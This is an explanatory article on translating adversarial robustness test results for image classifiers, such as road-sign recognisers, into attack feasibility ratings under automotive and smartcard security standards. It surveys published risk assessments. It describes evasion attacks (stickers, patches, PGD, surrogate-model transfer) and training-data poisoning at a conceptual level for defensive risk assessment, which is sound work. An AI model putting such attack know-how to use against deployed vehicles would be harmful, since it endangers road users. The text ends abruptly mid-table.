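# Converting adversarial robustness test results into attack feasibility ratings

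## What robustness tests measure and what a feasibility rating asks

Adversarial robustness testing means attacking a machine-learning model under controlled conditions to find out how easily it makes mistakes. The results are numbers, such as percentages, distances and counts. Engineers who assess the security of a whole product need a coarser measure. They give each way of attacking the product an attack feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low, where "high" means the attack is easy to carry out. This is routine in the car industry. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment for type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale.

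Cars increasingly depend on neural networks to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians, and researchers have been fooling such networks in laboratories for over a decade. An analyst may therefore have a robustness report on a sign-recognition network and need to assign an attack feasibility rating. Deriving the rating from the report is difficult because the two measure different things.

### Evasion attacks and the attacker's knowledge

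Most robustness tests simulate evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model but leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, an attacker might compute a faint pattern and add it to a photograph of a stop sign. A network that classified the original photograph correctly then labels the altered one "speed limit", although a person still sees a stop sign. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls such an altered input an adversarial example.

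Attackers usually find the pattern with a method borrowed from training. Training adjusts a network's internal weights step by step to reduce its error, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. According to NIST, two research groups discovered this independently in 2013. The pattern can also be applied to physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" rather than "yield". Targeted attacks are usually harder.

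How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and can compute directly which pixels to change. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker who sees outputs can repeatedly change an image a little and check the model's answer, which goes faster if the model returns its confidence as well as a label. An attacker who sees nothing can build or obtain a surrogate model and design the attack on that, and the attack often carries over to the real target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.

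According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks despite their strong assumptions because these attacks test a system against the worst case. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical. Before running any test, a tester has to choose a threat model, which is a combination of the attacker's knowledge, aims and abilities. Strictly, the numbers in the test report hold only for that threat model.

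### Four outputs of a robustness test

The headline figure is usually the attack success rate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs of road signs and the model classifies 920 of them correctly when they are clean. The tester attacks those 920, and 690 flip to a wrong label. The attack success rate is 690 out of 920, or 75%. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still gets right under attack, is the remaining 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. The figures do not add up to 100% because they have different denominators. The 80 photographs that the model misread without any help lower the robust accuracy and play no part in the success rate. Under this way of counting,

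robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here is 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23.

Some testers count differently. The OECD catalogue of AI metrics defines attack success rate as successful attacks divided by attempts, but does not specify which images count as attempts. A tester who divided the same 690 flips by all 1,000 photographs would report 69%. One who counted every wrong answer under attack, including the 80 photographs the model misclassified before the attack, would report 77%. The gap is small for a model with 92% clean accuracy but grows as clean accuracy drops. This matters for defended models because defences often reduce accuracy.

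*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking (getting a language model to do what its developer meant to prevent), treats the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that is undefined until someone specifies the success criteria, the kinds of attack goal, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. For a picture classifier, the success criterion is simple enough because a label is either wrong or it isn't, but the conditions need to be specified as carefully as they do for a language model.

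One of those conditions is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test allows. Without a budget the exercise would be pointless, because an attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of something else and claim success. Testers usually set the budget as a bound on a mathematical distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, each a long list of numbers between 0 and 1:

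- L-infinity distance: the largest |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all positions i. In plain words, it is the biggest change to any single number in the image, however many numbers change.
- L2 distance: the square root of the sum of all (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². This is ordinary straight-line distance, and it adds up the changes over the whole image.

Two changes to a picture can have almost the same L2 distance but very different L-infinity distances. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. Shifting every number by 8/255, which most people would not notice, gives an L-infinity distance of about 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives an L2 distance of 1.73 but an L-infinity distance of 1, the maximum. A sticker on a road sign changes a patch of pixels so much that both distances are large, although a passing driver may take it for ordinary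 vandalism. Neither distance measures how hard it is to make the change in the physical world.

The query count is the number of times an attack must submit an input to the target model and see its output. It applies to black-box attacks that work by trial and error, and NIST reports that recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack designed wholly on a surrogate model may need no queries to the target, but someone must still obtain or train the surrogate.

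A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the model's answer provably does not change under any attack, including ones not yet invented. In randomized smoothing, a common technique, the system classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. A proof then converts the size of that majority into an L2 radius, with a stated statistical confidence. NIST notes that the guarantee typically covers only some of the test images. It also does not extend beyond the radius, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 on the small picture above would not cover even the one pixel turned from black to white.

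### The rating inside a risk assessment

Feasibility ratings are part of a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The road-vehicle version comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which expresses risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that brings about a threat scenario, and the standard defines the attack feasibility of a path as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions".

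Breier and Hou list seven activities in the procedure. In the stop sign example, the analyst first identifies an asset whose integrity matters, the output of the sign-recognition network. The threat scenario is that someone makes the car misread a stop sign. The damage scenario is a collision at the junction, and its impact on safety would be rated severe on a scale from negligible to severe. In the attack path, someone trains a surrogate model, uses it to design a sticker, prints the sticker and puts it on the sign. The analyst rates the feasibility of that path and combines the rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The last activity is deciding whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

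Several paths can normally lead to the same collision. Someone could also cover the sign or steal it. The standard gives the example of taking the highest feasibility among the paths, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) does this by picking the path with the lowest effort score. A robustness test normally covers only one attack or one family of attacks, so it can inform the rating of a path but cannot determine the rating of the threat scenario while an easier path remains open.

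To rate a path, an analyst can score its attack potential, the effort that the attack demands. The method adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from the standard's Annex G:

| Factor | What it covers | Levels and points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding a weakness, then developing and applying the attack | Up to 1 day (0), up to 1 week (1), up to 1 month (4), up to 6 months (17), more than 6 months (19) |
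| Specialist expertise | The skill that the attacker needs | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item or component | How closely guarded the necessary information is | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | The access that the attacker needs | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
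| Equipment | The tools that the attacker needs | Standard (0), specialized (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |
| **Sum of the five** | **Attack feasibility rating** | **High up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, very low from 25 upwards** |

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give the same bands, and the same labels and points for every factor except elapsed time. For elapsed time, they assign 0 points for one week, 1 for one month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years. It is worth checking which time scale a ready-made template uses.

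More points mean a harder attack, and a harder attack gets a lower rating, so the two scales run in opposite directions, which often causes confusion. The steps are also uneven. The "high" band is 14 points wide, "medium" is 6 and "low" is 5, while going from "up to 1 month" to "up to 6 months" adds 13 points. An attack that takes an expert a week with specialized equipment, public information and easy access scores 12, which is still rated high.

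Suppose, as an invented example, that the sticker attack takes an expert (6) up to a month (4), using public information (0) and standard equipment (0), and that the expert can reach the sign easily (1). The total is 11, which gives a high feasibility rating. If the attack works only with the network's actual weights, which the supplier holds as strictly confidential, the total rises by 11 to 22 and the rating is low. If development also takes up to six months instead of one, the total is 35 and the rating is very low. The attack success rate could be 75% in all three cases.

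Breier and Hou found the same spread with a hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a control unit while it checks its own software. Developing the attack for the first time scores 27 points, which gives a feasibility rating of very low. Repeating it from a published procedure scores 11, 15 or 21, depending on the attacker's access to the vehicle, so the same attack on the same chip can receive any of the four ratings. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

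Annex G also offers two methods, neither of which takes a success rate as an input. One uses the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for grading security flaws. The other considers only whether the attack comes over a network, from an adjacent or local position, or through physical access.

### From a success rate to an effort score

A robustness test measures how often an attack works when the attacker's access, budget and number of queries are fixed, while a feasibility rating measures the means an attacker needs for an attack that works. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from a vendor of risk-assessment software, gives the reason for rating effort rather than probability: "attackers don't roll dice, they choose the path with the least effort". An attacker who needs to succeed on only one sign at one junction, and can choose which,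 has little interest in the average success rate over 1,000 photographs.

Some parts of a test report do relate to the five factors. The assumption of white-box access bears on knowledge of the item, and a query count bears on elapsed time and perhaps on the window of opportunity. But these are mostly test conditions rather than the headline result, and the standard has no rule for converting either into points. As Breier and Hou observe, it does not prescribe how to rate feasibility; the points table is an example in an annex. In practice, analysts rely on judgement. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, carried out a TARA for driving perception and state that they assigned the risk levels using their own judgement.

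Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attack's effort as well as its effect. They used a poisoning attack, which corrupts a model through its training data, on a network for German road signs. Tampering with half of the training images cut accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9% of a processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no common unit for these quantities and left them as separate values for the reader to interpret. Even time, the most familiar of them, fits the standard's table poorly. Seventeen minutes would score 0 points, but elapsed time in the table includes finding the weakness and developing the attack, while the measured time covers only the computer's work. It also leaves out getting hold of the training data, which is arguably the hard part.

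With no rule to go by, an analyst can err in either direction.

An analyst can overrate an attack that is impractical outside the laboratory. For example, an analyst might rate feasibility "high" because a white-box attack with a small L-infinity budget succeeded on 98% of test images. To repeat that attack on a moving car, someone would need the network's weights and a way to write altered pixel values into the image stream between camera and network. A person with that much access to the car's electronics could probably cause a crash in simpler ways. Strictly confidential knowledge (11 points), a difficult window of opportunity (10) and expert skill (6) add up to 27, which makes the feasibility very low even without counting time or equipment.

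Evidence about real attackers is limited, but it is consistent with this. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The study may have missed more sophisticated attacks, because a sample that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. Still, it suggests that the attack with the highest success rate in a paper may not be the one to worry about. The threat scenario can still deserve a high rating. Blurring an image takes little effort, and if that works, the easiest-path rule makes the scenario's feasibility high, however the analyst rates the pixel attack.

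An analyst can also make the opposite error and underrate an attack's feasibility because the test was weak. If a tester runs a black-box attack on the same 1,000 photographs, stops after 50 queries per image and reports a 5% success rate, the result shows only that 50 queries were too few for most of the images. An attacker who can send 1,000 queries per image may succeed far more often, so the 5% rate doesn't establish that the attack is difficult.

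A successful attack shows that, under the test's conditions, an attacker needs no more time, skill, access or equipment than the tester used, but a failed attack does not establish a minimum. Only a proof, such as a certified radius, can rule attacks out, and only for small changes of the kind it covers.

The danger of rating feasibility too low is greatest when the model has a defence, such as adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), because the analyst may credit a low attack success rate to the defence and lower the rating. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that researchers had tested against relatively weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, each designed around a particular defence.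 An analyst who had lowered a rating from high to low because of one of those original evaluations would have had to raise it again, perhaps after the car was on the road.

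## How published risk assessments rate adversarial attacks

Several research groups have published risk assessments of AI-based driving, although no rule exists for turning test results into ratings. Their worked examples show which facts about an attack raise or lower its rating. Measured success rates rarely affect the rating, and measured performance makes little difference in the one assessment below that scores it.

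### Levels set by judgement

Pavlitska and colleagues combined TARA with the equivalent procedure for accidents, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the functional safety standard ISO 26262. HARA grades a malfunction by its severity, how often a vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and whether the driver can still avoid harm. They applied both procedures to a camera-based perception module in a car that can drive itself under some conditions. Starting from five weaknesses of neural networks, they used HARA to look for possible accidents and TARA to look for possible attacks.

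One of these weaknesses is lack of robustness, for which the TARA has three threat scenarios. In the first, an attacker places a crafted object in the scene to corrupt the sensor data. The team rated the feasibility of this attack as medium and gave "physical access" as the reason. In the second, an attacker slips manipulated images into the training data, and the team rated feasibility as high because of "easy injection". In the third, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road, and the team rated feasibility as medium because the attack "needs physical proximity". All three scenarios came out as high risks.

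These ratings don't use success rates, perturbation budgets or query counts. The reasons given are a few words long and vary in kind across the table. Physical access and proximity concern where the attacker has to be. The team also rated feasibility as medium because the triggering input is rare, which concerns frequency, and as low because monitoring would detect the attack, which assumes that monitoring is installed. The sticker's rating is also hard to derive from the standard's points table. Proximity belongs under window of opportunity, where even the most difficult level adds only 10 points, and a total of 10 still means high feasibility. For a medium rating, the attack would also have to require something else, such as expert skill.

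The table lists adversarial training as a treatment for the sticker attack, but the team did not rate the attack again with it in place, so it is unclear whether they expected the training to reduce the feasibility to low, or to change it at all. They call their levels subjective and suggest that incident data or validation by several experts could improve them.

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews over 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and the copying of models, and introduces qualitative measures of exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that it is not a complete TARA. Grosse and Alahi found a critical need for more realistic security evaluations, and too little work on whole systems and on whether attacks transfer between models. If they are right, many published success rates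 would be a poor basis for a rating even if there were a rule for using them.

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, set success rates aside and asked what an attacker must have. They compared 14 published evasion attacks by four possible requirements:

- The model's parameters. Manufacturers guard these closely, so the requirement is often unrealistic.
- The model's output. An attacker who works by trial and error would need a copy of the target vehicle's recognition model to query.
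- Direct control of the input. This depends on having already broken into the vehicle's internal network.
- A physical object, such as a patch. This is more realistic, but the attacker has to know which road the vehicle will take, and weather or light can spoil the effect.

These requirements resemble the knowledge and window-of-opportunity factors in the points table, but the comparison records only whether an attack needs each one. One difficulty is that an experiment may assume more than the attack needs. Researchers often use the target's parameters because they have them, when a surrogate might have worked. Marchiori and colleagues accept that attacks computed on a surrogate can transfer to the target, but they cite evidence that simple manipulations made without such computation often work better.

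A feasibility rating can also take into account how far an attack has got outside the laboratory. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of concreteness for estimating how likely a threat is, from theoretical research with no particular application up to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. On such a scale, two attacks that exist only in theory get the same level even if one succeeds on 40% of test images and the other on 98%. The scale can also underrate feasibility, because an attack may be easy even if nobody has carried it out yet.

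### Scoring the effort and leaving out the effect

In the University of California report *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and sorted the attacks into eight types. For each type, they estimated a numerical "daily-life risk", the likelihood that someone would actually use it. This is closer to a feasibility rating than to a risk value because it leaves out the harm done.

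They defined seven metrics. One is effectiveness, which they say researchers commonly report as the attack success rate. The others are the attacker's knowledge, robustness to conditions such as weather, deployability, stealthiness, cost, and whether the researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle. They based the scores on only deployability, stealthiness and cost, which they considered the most direct. They gave each a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with 1 most favourable to the attacker, and multiplied the three values.

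| Attack type | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
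| Acoustic signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Laser attacks illustrate why the ranking did not start from success rates. Researchers have reported high success rates for them, but the set-up costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. The top-ranked attack needs no adversarial computation. Someone puts up a life-size picture of a pedestrian, and a system that relies on cameras alone may mistake it for a person and brake. A robustness test that adds small perturbations to photographs would not cover this attack.

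Chakraborty and Chen plan to add the remaining four metrics. If they added effectiveness on the same scale, a high success rate could never raise a score, because the largest possible value is 1. The laser would stay at 0.04 even with the highest effectiveness value, and the printed image would drop from 1 to 0.33 if it seldom worked. The success rate would then act as a filter on attacks that are otherwise easy, which is arguably its right role.

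The scores support little more than a ranking. Chakraborty and Chen state that the values are subjective and that obtaining real ones requires a user study. They justify the multiplication by assuming that the metrics affect the attacker's choice independently, but this assumption is not enough to make the product a probability. For example, if an attacker would use the attack half the time whatever the values of two metrics, the correct probability would be 0.5, but the formula would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and give 0.25.

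### A robustness factor in the effort score

Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, did give measured performance a place in the rating. The method, which Ghosh and colleagues had published in an earlier form in 2023, adds an "AI robustness factor" to the usual five factors of attack potential. A more robust model gets more points. The total runs from 0 to 18, in bands of 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18. Ghosh applied it to three cases, using performance figures from other researchers' papers:

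| Case | Measured result | Robustness factor | Other five factors | Total | Feasibility as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed posters attack speed-limit recognition; defence in place | Accuracy of 80–90%, judged good | 3 | 14 | 17 | Low |
| Patch on the back of a truck; three defences tried | AUROC of 0.5–0.6, judged poor | 2 | 7 | 9 | Moderate |
| Traffic-cone detection in abnormal conditions; no defence | 65.8% | 1 | 7 | 8 | High |

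(AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes, and guessing would score 0.5.)

The measured results have little influence on these levels. Elapsed time and equipment account for seven of the eight points of difference between the poster and the truck patch, and the robustness factor accounts for one. If the poster case had received the lowest robustness score in the table, its total would have been 15 and its feasibility would still have been low.

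The factor also covers performance in normal and abnormal conditions, as well as adversarial ones. The scores of 3, 2 and 1 match the number of conditions in which Ghosh judges that the model performs well. On that reading, resisting the attack adds only one point, and the difference in score between the truck patch and the traffic cones comes from poor performance in abnormal conditions, which do not involve an attacker. Of the nine performance judgements across the three cases, Ghosh based three on published measurements and assumed the other six.

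Scoring robustness as a separate factor also risks counting it twice. Ghosh plausibly argues that a less robust model lets an attacker succeed with less time, skill and equipment, but the scores for those three factors then already reflect the model's robustness. Defences can also enter the calculation another way, because Ghosh divides the final risk value by a term that grows with how detectable and controllable the attack is. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, object that the method complicates the risk calculation. Their own sixth factor is the vehicle's level of automation, because a driver or remote operator may be able to step in.

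### Tests that lead to a pass or fail

An audit avoids the conversion problem by checking whether a system meets set requirements, rather than rating how feasible an attack is. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) drew up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, a study involving Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They tried three of the requirements on a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained on a public set of German road signs with 43 classes. One requirement was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error, and as an example they required an accuracy above 90%.

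They first used simulated heavy rain as the worst case. The classifier reached 79% accuracy on 2,580 images, which was too low to pass. They then replaced the rain with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common white-box attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. Accuracy fell to 21%, and the classifier failed again.

Here the test result feeds directly into the decision because the requirement and the test use the same unit. But the verdict depends on a threshold and a perturbation budget that someone has to choose. If the budget of 0.3 is an L-infinity distance, as is usual for PGD, the attack could shift every pixel value by almost a third of its range, roughly ten times the 8/255 that most people would not notice. A smaller budget would probably have given higher accuracy and possibly a pass. The verdict also doesn't distinguish between rain, which needs no attacker, and an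 attack that needs the model's weights and control of its input. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that physical attacks pose the larger threat and that testing against them matters more.

They rated the ease of attack separately, before running any test. While choosing a function to audit, they graded ten driving functions by how easily someone could attack the AI component. The grades depended mainly on whether an attack scales, whether the literature contains demonstrations, and what access an attacker needs. They rated attacks on a traffic-sign assistant as simple, on adaptive cruise control as complex, and on driver monitoring as unrealistic. They did not revise the traffic-sign grade in light of the 21% accuracy, and it is not obvious that they should have, because the grade concerned access and know-how, which the test assumed the attacker already had.

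### How consistent the ratings are

The ratings depend mostly on judgement, and the assessments do not agree well even on familiar attacks. For example, an attacker using a sticker has to go to the object and attach it. Pavlitska and colleagues treated this as an obstacle and rated the attack medium, while Chakraborty and Chen gave patches full marks for deployability because placing one takes little effort.

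Assessments disagree more about poisoned training data. Pavlitska and colleagues rated it high because they considered injection easy. Marchiori and colleagues left poisoning out of their comparison, arguing that carmakers will have to produce their own datasets and check them by hand. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, a scheme that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoning scores 3.8 and sensor spoofing 3.0, but both have the same score for exploitability, the component closest to feasibility. Poisoning ranks higher only because it scores higher for affected users and discoverability.

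Feasibility ratings for data poisoning depend largely on who the attacker is. A carmaker's training data may be very hard for an outsider to reach but not for a supplier. The NIS Cooperation Group's EU-wide assessment, *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), lists among its top risks a government or military pressuring suppliers into changing how an automated driving system works. A poisoning rating that does not specify the attacker's position could reasonably be either high or very low.

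Errors in applying a scheme add to the inconsistency. Before introducing the robustness factor, Ghosh did a conventional TARA of object classification using the standard's points. A remote attack that dazzles the camera with lens flare scores 34, far into the "very low" band, but the table lists its feasibility as medium. Ghosh's formula calculates risk as 1 plus the impact times the feasibility, where severe impact counts as 2, medium feasibility as 1.5 and very low feasibility as 0. The published safety risk is therefore 4, but the correct band would have given the minimum of 1. Ghosh later lists camera spoofing among the threats that warrant treatment. The traffic-cone case contains a similar error, since it is rated "high" although its total of 8 belongs in the middle band.

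To test whether the choice of scheme affects the rating, Röttgermann and colleagues compared the points table with HEAVENS, another automotive method, which scores expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3 but leaves out elapsed time. They set the points for elapsed time at half the sum of the other four factors, and mapped the five HEAVENS levels onto the four feasibility levels. The four factors have 256 possible combinations of scores. They report that the two schemes agreed on 189 of these, that HEAVENS gave a lower rating in 12 and a higher one in 55, and that the ratings never differed by more than one level. The 12 lower ratings are the most concerning, because a rating that is too low can remove a requirement to reduce the risk.

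But these counts are hard to reproduce from the published rules. One example is an attack that a layman could carry out with standard equipment, but only with strictly confidential knowledge and difficult access. The four factors add up to 21 points and elapsed time adds 10.5, for a total of 31.5, which is rated very low. HEAVENS gives the same attack 3 + 3 = 6, which is medium, two levels higher. Over all 256 combinations, the points method as described yields "very low" 150 times and HEAVENS at most 35 times, so the two could agree on no more than 141. The figure of 189 may depend on a step that the paper does not describe, or it may be a mistake.

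Even a perfect match would show only that the two schemes use similar arithmetic, because both received identical inputs in every comparison. In practice, people choose the inputs. Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose differently and say that a numerical scheme cannot remove that uncertainty.

Small differences between raters can change the feasibility rating. Suppose one analyst scores the hypothetical sticker attack at 11 points. A second analyst who thinks the attacker needs restricted rather than public information would add 3 points, which would lower the rating from high to medium. Either view is reasonable if neither analyst has seen the network attacked.

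There is little direct evidence on how often raters differ. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven TARA steps they examined depend on expert opinion, and they report a lack of literature on expert objectivity in TARA. The closest study they cite is a workshop by Khastgir and colleagues, where participants' experience and cultural biases influenced the results. The workshop concerned HARA, which covers accidental hazards, so it does not measure how far analysts would agree about attacks on a machine-learning model.

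Their remedy is an objectivity index that accompanies each risk value. The experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality, and the index is the average of these scores. Readers can use it to judge how confident the experts are in their own process, but two teams could both score highly and still rate the same attack differently. Measuring agreement would require several analysts to rate the same attacks independently, from the same test reports, and then compare their ratings.

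## Ratings based on the effort an attacker needs

Laboratories that certify smartcards, the chip cards used for payment and identification, also score attacks by effort. Their rules are much more detailed than the example table for cars and settle questions that the driving assessments left to judgement, such as whose working time counts and how to score an attack that usually fails. Most of these rules can also be applied to neural networks, although they weren't written for them.

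The general method comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) uses the same five factors and point values as the car table, with extra steps for elapsed time. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guidance document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts the method to smartcards. The European Commission had not yet made this version binding when ENISA published it. In both documents, the ratings describe attack potential, so a high rating means the attack is hard.

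### Identification and exploitation

ENISA divides every attack into two phases. Identification covers creating the attack, building any equipment it needs, and showing that it succeeds on the product. It ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different person does this and has the script.

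Evaluators score each factor once for each phase and add up all the points. For elapsed time the points are:

| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |

An attack that takes three weeks to develop and two hours to repeat scores 3 + 3 = 6 points for time. The same amount of time scores more points in exploitation (repeating the attack) than in development, presumably because every repetition takes that time again.

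The script usually makes exploitation easier in other ways too. An expert may have needed reverse engineering to find the right moment to disturb a chip, but a less skilled person can read that moment from the script. Evaluators also rarely give points for secret knowledge in exploitation, because the script already contains it. In the extreme case, identification reveals a master key that all the cards share, and exploitation scores no points.

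ENISA calls this full sharing of the script a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves. After a date that the certification bodies agree on, evaluators also stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into inventing a new type of attack. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and software, applies the split beyond hardware to rate attacks found in software evaluations.

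### Estimating the minimum attack path

An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product. After the evaluation, ENISA requires an estimate of how long the minimum attack path would take, which may differ from how long the evaluator worked. The estimate excludes time spent on tests that the attack did not need. It can also exceed the time worked, because a laboratory may own procedures from earlier evaluations that outsiders would have to develop for themselves, and the rating should reflect the difficulty for outsiders.

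The same correction applies to a robustness test. Suppose a tester spends a month comparing 30 attack settings and finds one that fools the network within an hour. An outsider would need more than an hour, because they would not know which setting to use, but probably less than a month, because they could stop at the first setting that worked. The tester is best placed to estimate how long an outsider would take.

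Evaluators do not have to finish every attack. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they can work out how an attacker would get the rest, for example by trying all remaining possibilities. They can also extrapolate the elapsed time beyond four months, but only from well-understood measurements that show how the time scales, not from intuition or a lucky success. If the developer challenges a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do extra testing. Under this rule, a measured curve of success against computing effort might support an estimate for somewhat more effort, but tests on stored photographs would not support an estimate for a sign in the rain, because no known scale factor connects the two.

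ENISA gives the highest resistance rating to an attack that is "not practical", meaning an attacker could not complete it soon enough for it to be useful. The limit depends on the scenario. A week-long attack is not practical if the card holds only its owner's keys and the bank deactivates them within days of a reported loss, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time after which issuers replace a generation of cards.

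Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, propose a more limited procedure for the AI components of automated vehicles. The evaluator surveys published evasion attacks on comparable functions and tries to exploit them within fixed limits on time and other resources. Because exploiting them can take a lot of time and resources, the developer supplies arguments about whether the known attacks could apply. This keeps the evaluation manageable, but the result depends on the limits, and Bannour and colleagues note that 10 days of analysis do not yield the same result as 40. If the attacks fail, the verdict depends largely on arguments from the developer, who wants the product to pass.

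An attack may also fail because the tester made a mistake. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), testers have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, so an evaluation needs extra checks on the attack itself. If an analyst rates a failed attack as difficult, the rating may reflect a programming error rather than the model's robustness.

### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

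Neither the smartcard guidance nor the general methodology has a factor for success rate, but both deal with unreliable attacks. ENISA treats unreliability as a need for more copies of the product. If an attack works only with some probability on a given card, the attacker has to try several cards, and the points for access rise:

| Cards needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
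| Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| More than 100 | 3 | 6 |

An attack that works on 95% of cards needs one or two cards and scores 0. An attack that works on 5% needs 20 cards on average, which adds 3 points if the attacker needs that many in both phases. A 19-fold difference in success rate therefore changes the total by 3 points, on a scale where the highest resistance level starts at 31.

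For attacks that disturb a chip while it runs, ENISA says the precision and reliability an attacker needs depend on the application. Sometimes the disturbance has to be precise and certain to work, and sometimes one success in 10 or even 100 attempts is enough.

Common Criteria has a worked example with a much lower success rate. A terminal accepts a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 7654. In the worst case the user chooses only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, so one guess succeeds about 0.02% of the time. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours because the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour without locking. The whole attack scores 1 point. (By the methodology's table, easy access should add another point, but the conclusion would be the same.) The score depends on how long the attacker takes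 to succeed, and here the attacker can easily keep guessing.

The basic model leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely coincidence, although an evaluator may cite the coincidence to justify a different rating. So a low success rate can affect the rating, but only if the attacker can't overcome it by trying again.

The rule about extra cards does not transfer directly to a neural network. Chips of the same type vary, so a disturbance that fails on one may succeed on the next. Cars with the same software version run identical copies of the network, so if a patch fails in front of one car, it will also fail in front of the next car that sees it from the same angle in the same light. Because the variation comes from the scene, a 5% success rate over test images does not mean that the attack works on one car in 20. The attack may work nearly every time at a few junctions and never elsewhere,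 and an attacker with a surrogate model could look for those junctions in advance.

### From the test report to the five factors

For each factor in the car table, a robustness test supplies some evidence and leaves a gap:

| Factor | Relevant part of the test | What the analyst has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Computing time, number of queries, number of settings tried | Human working time, including finding the weakness and preparing a surrogate |
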